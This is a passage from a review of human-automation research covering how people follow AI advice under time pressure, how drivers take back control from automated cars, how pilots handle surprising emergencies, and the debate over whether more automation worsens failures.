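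The equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. If the estimates were independent of each other, the true difference could still be about four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with 7%. The time limit also made experts less accurate when they worked alone, so they may have had fewer correct judgements to overturn, which could hide a greater tendency to follow wrong advice.

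Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

When experts followed the AI to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the time limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues treat this difference as a description of their sample and did not test it for significance. The errors varied widely, and with only 19 in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

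They did find a significant effect when they measured how closely experts followed the AI across all of the images:

reliance = change from own estimate ÷ (change from own estimate + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

An expert who estimated 20% alone and 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it. This suggests that hurried experts followed the AI more closely, but the formula counts any change as reliance, even a change away from the AI. An expert who went from 20% to 10% would still score 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. The average could therefore also have risen because hurried experts' estimates varied more.

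The AI still reduced pathologists' average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A hospital that looked only at these averages would see a good case for using the AI when pathologists are rushed, but it would miss the harm unless it also counted the overturned judgements.

### Explaining the advice, or delaying it

If hurried people accept advice because checking it takes too long, clearer explanations might help. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* with people who assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle, and participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice. Some saw a more transparent version, which gave them more insight into the recommendation.

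The shorter time limit made people less accurate in deciding when to use the advice, and Salatino and colleagues note that participants detected fewer of its errors. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. A hurried person still has to read an explanation and compare it with the facts. Operators had the same difficulty with expert systems that explained their diagnoses during an emergency. More transparent advice can still help, but designers shouldn't expect it to make a 12-second decision as good as a 25-second one.

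Delaying the advice until the person has answered is another option, and Swaroop and colleagues' results show what it costs. Under time pressure, people took an average of 41 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first and 55 seconds when it came after their own answer. At those speeds, a 20-minute session allows about 29 puzzles in the first case and 22 in the second. Combining this with the accuracy scores and the rates of following poor advice gives:

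| | Puzzles in 20 minutes | Total score | Poor recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | about 29 | about 22 | about 7 |
| Own answer first | about 22 | about 17 | about 4 |

Delaying the advice nearly halves the number of poor recommendations people follow, but it lowers the total score by about a quarter. The delay might be worthwhile for a doctor whose mistakes are serious and whose patients can wait, but it would be a bad choice if patients were dying while they waited.

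Delaying advice until people have given their own answer may help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two groups by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the group that followed it more often was 55% accurate when advice came first and 70% accurate when it came after their own answer. The other group did about equally well either way. The analysis was exploratory, but participants' tendency to follow poor advice was fairly stable from the first half of the session to the second. A system might therefore learn for which people and problems it should delay advice.

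### Drone strikes and chatbots

Two recent experiments extend this research to decisions with a moral side and to advice from a language model, but neither directly measures how often hurried people accept wrong advice.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy to act as drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, weighing enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure. In some blocks, an AI made a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers expected participants to rely on the AI more when they had less time.

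The researchers reported no effect of time pressure on the percentage of attacks, but that percentage is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the scenarios, someone who always followed it and someone who ignored it and attacked at random would both attack in about half. To measure reliance, the researchers would have needed to compare each decision with the advice, especially when the advice was wrong.

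Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they were hurried. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The AI lowered the average more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Feeling less responsible might make someone less willing to question advice, but the experiment did not test that.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and most could also ask a chatbot about the documents. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

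In a pilot study without a deadline, people took an average of 20 minutes. Participants in the main experiment had either 10 minutes (a time-pressure ratio of about 2) or 30 minutes (a ratio of about 0.67). Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
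|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start got the highest essay scores when the deadline was 10 minutes, but people who began alone did best when it was 30 minutes. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but the comparisons between individual groups were less clear. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those who got the chatbot for only the last three minutes or so, many of whom could not make good use of it, but not significantly higher than people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the four groups' scores was significant.

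Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants probably had few errors to catch. The experiment is therefore most similar to Rice and Keller's, in which hurried people benefited from a highly reliable aid. Researchers could measure how often people follow wrong advice by planting false claims in some of the chatbot's answers and counting how many appear in participants' essays under each deadline.

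Other measures suggest that people with a chatbot might struggle to catch such claims even when they have plenty of time. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of 7 on recall of the documents' main ideas, compared with 2.99 for those who never had it. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44%. They had enough time to read the sources, but having the chatbot from the start seems to have made them less likely to do so.

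## How well do drivers take back control at short notice?

Unlike a person who can reject a recommendation they doubt, a driver has to take over when the car can no longer drive itself, sometimes within seconds and at full speed.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong, even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, such as a series of beeps with a message.

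A Level 2 driver, like the Uber operator in Tempe, may not notice that anything is wrong, while a Level 3 driver gets a warning but may know nothing about the traffic when the warning comes.

### The steps of a takeover

After a request, a Level 3 driver has to:

1. notice the sound, message or vibration
2. look up at the road
3. put their hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal
4. understand what is happening
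5. choose what to do, such as braking or changing lanes
6. do it

These steps can overlap, so researchers have to decide when a takeover has happened. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel is less informative, because reaching for it is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones.

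Takeover time leaves out most of the last step, so the driver also needs some time to spare:

time left for the manoeuvre = time allowed − takeover time

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take back control. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second, or about 233 metres in seven seconds. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond and the car doesn't slow down by itself, 143 metres remain. To stop in that distance, the driver must brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. A driver who takes five seconds has only 67 metres left and must brake more than twice as hard, at about 8.3 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for most cars on a dry road.

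### What 129 studies found

The 2.7 seconds in this example is close to the average in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

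Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows the effect of changing one thing at a time:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time allowed | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
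| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each rest on five or fewer studies.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, holding a device added 26% to takeover time and having to allow for other road users added 20%. For a typical urgent takeover of 2.15 seconds, a device adds 0.56 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. The model multiplies the two effects, so a driver holding a phone with traffic alongside would take about 3.25 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would travel another 37 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds.

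Mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect in the model if they left the eyes and hands free. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), likewise found that tasks using the eyes, mind and hands caused the largest delays, while those using only the eyes and mind caused smaller ones. A driver who is typing a message has to put the phone down and move an arm, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this can take longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request.

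Drivers respond sooner when they have less time. In an earlier review, Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to take over and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they need to. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors and settle into their seats before taking over.

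Drivers given longer allowances respond more slowly but can still have more time left for the manoeuvre. In Eriksson and Stanton's figures, that time rises from 1.86 to 3.96 seconds, so slower responses don't mean that longer allowances are worse. The pattern also suggests that time pressure is unlikely to slow drivers' responses. Any harm it does should appear in how well they drive after they respond.

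### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers under heavy mental workload or with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers who measured only takeover time would have scored these as good takeovers. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* makes a similar criticism and also looks at how long drivers take to stabilise the car after taking over.

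Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, measured the speed and quality of takeovers in a simulator. Fifty-seven people rode in an automated car at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. The car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash, and they had to pass the crash and return to their lane. Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and one of three versions of a memory task. The task was to watch a moving box and press a button when its position matched an earlier one.

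Denser traffic made all six measures worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer in time to a collision. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more rushed. The harder memory tasks reduced satisfaction, increased perceived risk and brought drivers closer in time to a collision, but did not significantly affect braking, steering or how rushed drivers felt.

Some of the effect of traffic may reflect sensible driving. A driver who finds the next lane full has to brake and wait for a gap, so harder braking can be the right choice. But traffic and the memory task both reduced the margin before a collision, which is harder to explain as sensible driving.

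Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about five or six seconds left after their first deliberate input. Adding this to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives an allowance of about eight or nine seconds, more than in most experiments but less than the ten seconds Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers. But everyone in the experiment had seven seconds, so drivers with five or six left had responded in one or two. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled. To find out whether slower drivers would do as well with the same margin, researchers would have to vary the allowance. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, which did give drivers different margins, they preferred four seconds.

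### The hazard or the distraction?

If traffic matters more than the memory task, the work a driver faces after a request to take over may matter more than the work they were doing before it. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) varied both in *When Context Dominates*. Thirty-eight drivers in a simulator faced two hazards: a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, and a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking the left lane. Before each request, they had no other task, held a conversation, or did a spoken memory task.

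The researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. With no other task, the manoeuvre took an average of 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the vehicle. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task each changed these times by less than a second, and neither effect was significant.

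The 6.5-second difference in manoeuvre time mainly shows that the two hazards call for different driving. A driver has to watch where a pedestrian goes, but can settle on a plan at once when the hazard is a stationary vehicle. The longer manoeuvre therefore isn't necessarily a worse one.

The experiment was also a weak test of mental load because it did not clearly compare a high load with a low one. Drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less demanding than takeovers after no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong may itself be demanding, or that drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. With so few drivers, it is also possible that either task lengthened or shortened the pedestrian manoeuvre by about two and a half seconds.

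The result still fits the meta-analyses, because both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free. The memory task that reduced safety margins in Liang and colleagues' experiment required drivers to use their eyes and hands. A phone call before a takeover request is probably less of a problem than a text message, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

### When the driver has to keep watching

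Level 2 drivers should find it easier to take over because they are supposed to be looking at the road already. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined results from 41 articles, with 1,482 participants, that compared Level 2 driving with ordinary driving. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

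Workload was almost the same with the automation on or off (a difference of 0.04, not significant). But drivers looked away from the road more when it was on (0.51) and did more side tasks, such as texting (0.28). The increase in side tasks came mainly from three groups of simulator drivers, for whom the difference was 0.76. On real roads, it was 0.11 and not significant.

The finding of no difference in workload is more secure than such findings usually are, because Vasta and Biondi found signs that researchers had left non-significant results unpublished, which would tend to exaggerate a difference. However, different measures of workload gave different results. Drivers' reaction times to a signal suggested slightly more work with the automation on, while their own ratings suggested less work if they also had a side task.

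Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away because watching the automation is boring and they want more to do. If so, workload might be expected to fall with automation, but it wasn't lower. The explanation could still be right if looking around brings workload back up to its usual level, but comparing averages cannot show whether that happens. Either way, drivers stop watching without being overloaded, which is evidence against the idea that people lose touch with automation mainly when they are busy.

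The on-road results may understate how often drivers turn to tasks other than driving. An experimenter was in the car in nearly all of the studies, and people are less likely to pick up a phone with a researcher beside them. In one study, Cooper and colleagues let drivers choose when to switch the automation on. The drivers' workload was then the same with it on or off, although it had been lower with automation when the researchers decided.

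### Watching without acting

A driver can look at a hazard and still not act, because at Level 2 the car normally deals with hazards itself. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead also has to realise that the automation will not brake for it.

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h usually starts to brake 150 metres before a stopped vehicle, but this time it does not. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop, plus 33 metres for a reaction time of one second. The driver must therefore decide to brake at least 102 metres before the stopped vehicle. The car covers the 48 metres between these two points in about 1.4 seconds, so the driver has only that long to notice that it has not started braking. A driver who trusts the car and waits two seconds will hit the stopped vehicle, even if they are watching it the whole time.

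This is a coordination breakdown even if the driver is neither busy nor distracted. An earlier warning would help, but a system that failed to detect the stopped vehicle cannot give one. The driver could brake before the car normally would, but would then have to do so at every hazard, losing much of the benefit of automation.

Drivers may also pay less attention to what they see. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher had 20 young adults drive a simulator for five or six minutes at a time, with and without automation. The drivers pressed a button whenever they heard a rare high-pitched tone. The researchers measured the P3, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about a third of a second after such a tone.

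The P3 was smaller with the automation on, and drivers rated the driving as less demanding. Solís-Marcos and colleagues conclude that drivers were giving less attention to what was happening, even in drives too short for serious fatigue. This fits Young and Stanton's proposal that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do.

But researchers also use this response to measure workload, and Vasta and Biondi write that they usually take a larger response to mean that the person has more attention to spare. The smaller response would then mean that automation made driving harder, which conflicts with the drivers' own ratings. The explanation that the drivers paid less attention fits both results better. Even so, a weaker response to a tone is only indirect evidence of how a driver would respond to a hazard.

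### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, so they may respond less urgently. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are better at showing whether something speeds up or slows down a takeover than at predicting exactly how long it will take.

Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look better than they would be on the road. Liang and colleagues' participants had ten minutes of practice, knew that requests were coming and got one within 30 to 60 seconds whenever the automation started. Someone using such a car on an ordinary motorway could go for hours without a request. In most of the 129 studies, each person took over more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time, a difference of 33 metres at 120 km/h. The averages therefore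 understate how long a first takeover takes.

The averages also exclude the drivers in some experiments who never responded. These are the most dangerous cases, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot be used to estimate how likely a crash is or how much time would be safe. Crashes depend on the slowest few drivers, such as someone who has fallen asleep. Drivers varied more in conditions with longer average times, so anything that raises the average probably also increases the number of very slow responses.

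An experiment would have to be very large to measure such rare failures. If 500 takeovers in a simulator produced no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, assuming the takeovers were independent. At that rate, a driver who got one takeover request a week would crash about once every three years, and a manufacturer could not sell a car with that record.

In their review, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from Favarò and colleagues' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. That is less than half of the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulator-based studies. But the people in the real cars were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road. If so, their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is reading a message would take over. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83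 to 3.10 seconds, which suggests that their drivers faced different situations or that the companies measured takeovers differently.

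## Why do unfamiliar situations defeat people who do well in drills?

Most drivers never practise taking over from automation, but airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. Regulators require pilots' regular checks to follow standard scenarios, which makes the checks fair but predictable. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure only has to respond correctly, while a pilot in flight first has to recognise that an engine has failed.

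Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested both abilities. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator, and all of them responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

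The press release gives no count of these errors, so it shows the direction of the change in performance but not its size. The perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because even if 15% of all 747 pilots would fail such a drill, a random group of eighteen would all pass about one time in twenty.

Geven argues that pilots struggle because ordinary drills never make them practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. The changed emergencies may instead have been harder to identify, even for a pilot expecting trouble. The researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

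### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without.

The pilots had flown almost 7,000 hours on average. After a 20-minute briefing on how to recover from a stall, they practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average. Every pilot therefore had the correct response fresh in mind.

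For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that they would stall at a landmark about three minutes ahead. For the unexpected one, they led the pilots to believe that the session had moved on to illusions of balance, and asked them to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how the movement felt. About five seconds before the landmark, while the pilots were looking down to rate how sick they felt, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots and made no significant difference.

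Landman and colleagues scored each recovery on four points:

1. The pilot switched off the autothrottle at least two seconds before moving the controls.
2. The pilot began by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same moment.
3. The pilot pushed far enough and long enough to end the stall warning and not set it off again.
4. The pilot used the trim, which holds the nose at a chosen angle, to help push it down.

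The pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when they did not expect the stall. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because they had practised the recovery in the same session.

The sickness rating is a more serious problem. A pilot looking away from the instruments would notice the stall later, surprised or not, and might then rush the first steps. Landman and colleagues acknowledged that the distraction probably affected measures such as response time. A third version, in which pilots expected the stall but were looking away when it began, would show how much of the difference came from distraction.

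The four points also measure how well pilots followed a procedure, not whether they would have crashed. A pilot who switches off the autothrottle a second late fails the first point but may still recover safely.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe. A slow loss of airspeed can surprise a pilot without startling them, and an alarm can startle a pilot who expected it.

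In Landman and colleagues' experiment, the unexpected stall increased surprise more than startle, according to the pilots' own ratings and physiological measurements. This suggests that the pilots' difficulty came mostly from having to work out what was happening, although startle may have contributed. In an earlier experiment by Martin and colleagues, pilots took longer to respond to an event when a startling stimulus came with it.

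Startle causes a burst of stress, which can disrupt thinking and fine motor control. Stress also tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent. That helps when that is also the most informative thing, but a pilot who fixates on a loud alarm may miss a less noticeable change in airspeed.

Surprise also impairs performance by forcing people to reinterpret the situation. Psychologists use the word "frame" for the linked knowledge and procedures a person uses to interpret a situation. A pilot who expects an illusion of balance will at first interpret a strange movement as part of the illusion, even when the aircraft is stalling. To recover, the pilot has to replace that frame with another, which Landman and colleagues call reframing. This takes effort and often deliberate reasoning, so stress makes it harder. A pilot who expects the stall can prepare the right frame beforehand.

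Reframing also takes time. Suppose a pilot has 20 seconds to recover from a stall and the recovery takes 12:

- expected stall: 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6
- unexpected stall that takes 10 seconds to identify: (10 + 12) ÷ 20 = 1.1

The pilot is equally good at the recovery in both cases, but the time-pressure ratio is above 1 in the second. An unfamiliar situation can therefore create time pressure in an event that would be manageable in a drill. It also raises workload, because the pilot has to keep flying while looking for an explanation.

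Most surprises end harmlessly. Landman and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that automation surprises are quite frequent in airline service but usually have no consequences.

The reframing account fits these results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers recorded how surprised, startled and confused the pilots felt, not what they believed was happening at each moment. A pilot might identify the stall at once and still be slow to recall the procedure.

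### Why a wrong explanation is hard to give up

People interpret new information with the frame they already have, so a wrong frame can make contrary evidence look weaker than it is. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose an alarm has a harmless cause 99 times out of 100 and a serious one the other time. Each later reading is three times as likely if the cause is serious. The odds of a serious cause change with each reading:

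new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the reading is if the cause is serious

The odds of a serious cause start at 1 to 99. If each reading is independent evidence, they reach 81 to 99 after four readings and 243 to 99 after five. An operator who weighs the evidence correctly will think the harmless cause more likely until the fifth reading. An operator who interprets each reading by assuming the harmless explanation might treat it as only 1.5 times as likely if the cause is serious, and would then need twelve readings to change their mind.

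Even the unbiased operator keeps the wrong explanation through four readings, and an investigator might later say that the operator ignored warnings. The operator may still have good reason to act before the fifth reading. If shutting down a pump does little harm and a rupture would be a disaster, it makes sense to shut the pump down while a rupture still seems unlikely.

After a pipeline ruptured near Marshall, controllers mistook the rupture for a harmless break in the flow for over 17 hours, which shows that people can keep believing a wrong explanation even without a deadline. Stress and lack of time make it harder to rethink a situation, but people may also fail to rethink it simply because a familiar explanation accounts for most of the alarms.

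Drills give little practice at doubting a harmless explanation. On an ordinary flight, nearly every odd reading has a harmless cause. In a simulator session, trainees expect something to go wrong every few minutes and often know what it will be, so they start with the right explanation, or at least without much confidence in a harmless one.

Gaps in knowledge cause a related problem, and Woods and Sarter listed them among the causes of automation surprises. A pilot can misunderstand a rarely used autopilot mode for years without finding out, because routine flights and standard drills never depend on it. When an unusual event brings up that mode, the pilot has to build a new explanation but lacks some of the knowledge it requires.

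### The person or the system?

Other researchers look beyond one person's mind to the whole system of people and machines. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke examines failures in groups of several people and several machines, where the response depends on how they all interact. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the information the machine gives the crew. In its aviation examples, the autopilot's displays did not convey its state or behaviour, so the crew had incomplete information.

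An individual account of Air France 447 tries to explain why the copilot did not recognise the stall, and a system account tries to explain why the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and resumed when he made the correct input. Both explanations are useful, and they are compatible. Misleading evidence makes people slower to reframe a situation, and it does more harm when they are already surprised.

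Taking the system view also means looking at how people share information when a machine malfunctions. One experiment tested this with 22 pairs of people from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. Each pair flew a simulated drone with a pilot they believed to be an AI. One person planned the route, the other photographed targets, and all three team members communicated by text. The pilot was really a researcher following a script, which let the research team control when the supposed AI failed.

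The teams flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions. In nine of them, the researchers introduced two problems:

- a display failure, in which the photographer or the pilot lost information that a teammate could still see
- a pilot failure, in which the supposed AI repeated a question, flew on before the photographer had taken a picture, or misunderstood what the others told it

The researchers counted how often team members offered information without being asked and how often they requested it. They also sorted the teams into three groups by overall performance, including how many failures the teams overcame. The table shows how many times a minute team members offered information:

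| Teams | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing (8 teams) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium-performing (7 teams) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low-performing (7 teams) | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All three groups offered more information when something failed. The best teams increased it most for pilot failures, the more complex of the two kinds, while the weakest teams offered about the same amount for both. The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of messages, so the best teams were not simply more talkative.

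The best teams doubled their rate of requests, from 0.81 a minute with no failure to 1.63 during pilot failures. The researchers had expected good teams to ask fewer questions during failures, because asking and waiting takes longer than being told. But anticipating what a teammate needs is harder when nobody knows what has gone wrong.

The experiment is better evidence that teams differ in how far they adapt to a failure than that any one communication habit explains the difference. It doesn't show that offering more information makes a team better, because the researchers designed every failure so that teams could solve it only by exchanging information, and overcoming failures helped determine a team's performance group. The message counts also included the pilot's messages, and in one scripted failure the pilot asked the same question repeatedly, which would have raised the number of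 requests.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The more work automation had been doing, the more people might struggle when it leaves them with an unfamiliar problem. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make things worse when it fails. Several of them had tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

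The experiments measured performance in many different ways, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and by how well people performed with them, then calculated a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. Suppose an experiment compares four versions, and performance after a failure is best with the least automated version, third-best with the next, second-best with the one after that and worst with the most automated. The more automated version does better in one of the six possible pairs and worse in the other five, so tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 ≈ −0.67.

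Averaging tau across the experiments gave these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 |

The figures follow the predicted pattern. Tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation increases, so a tau of −0.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. A drop of one second counts as much as a drop of one minute if both are statistically significant.

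The benefit of more automation is better established than the harm. Only half of the experiments, nine in all, measured how people performed after the automation failed and they had to do the task themselves. In five of those nine, performance got worse with more automation. The statistical tests also covered only effects in the predicted direction, and gave probabilities of 0.031 for performance after failure and 0.049 for situation awareness. Testing for effects in either direction would roughly double both figures, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

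The method may have hidden some real effects. The researchers gave tied ranks to versions that did not differ significantly, so an experiment with no significant differences scored zero. A small experiment could therefore miss a real difference and pull the average towards zero.

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer much more when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments that crossed this line, the average tau for performance after failure was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation. But only two of those experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the figure justifies more research but is not a firm basis for design.

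### Do the results apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the experiments used simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and those four gave little support to the predicted pattern. According to their table, only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, had a result for performance after a failure, and its tau was zero.

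That zero is an example of the tied ranks. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, pointed out that the 20 controllers tended to do better without the aid than with it when it was unreliable. The difference was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full control room simulator. Eight crews of three each used four versions of a computerised system that guided them through procedures. The versions ranged from manual to one that carried out much of the procedure itself.

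The crews first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One stuck open, and they had to close a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble again. The valve that stuck and the disturbance that followed varied between scenarios.

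Crews did not handle the failure significantly worse with more automation, and their workload did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts. Their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying laboratory predictions to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure to test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when people lose their automated help. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response if the aid itself doesn't fail. They would have expected a test in which the system shut down or told operators to take a wrong step.

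Their objection is reasonable but is not enough to dismiss the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crews did have to step in, although they could still rely on what the system showed them. Endsley agreed with most of the other criticisms but accepted the stuck valve as a fair example of how automation fails in practice.

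She raised another problem, which matters more for unfamiliar situations. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the remedy was far from obvious, since some crews closed the block valve late and some never solved the problem. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that it stayed surprising, because a crew can expect a valve to stick and still not know what to do about it.

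Sample size is another weakness. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. An effect of 0.8 already counts as large. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the experiment might have been too small to detect effects on performance, and added data from two more scenarios. They still found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70), and reported a 94% chance of detecting an effect. That makes a large harmful effect less likely in this setting, but how small an effect it rules out depends on the effect size they assumed.

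Researchers also disagree about the improvement in situation awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant had been, and the experimenters compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of the scenario, operators might have worked out what they had not understood at the time.

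Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure because it did not interrupt the crews, and because the valve problem had recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not recalling one isolated event. Stopping people to question them does disrupt a realistic simulation. But situation awareness includes knowing the present state of the system, and these ratings mostly measured whether operators understood what was important, so the improvement may be genuine but covers only part of situation awareness.

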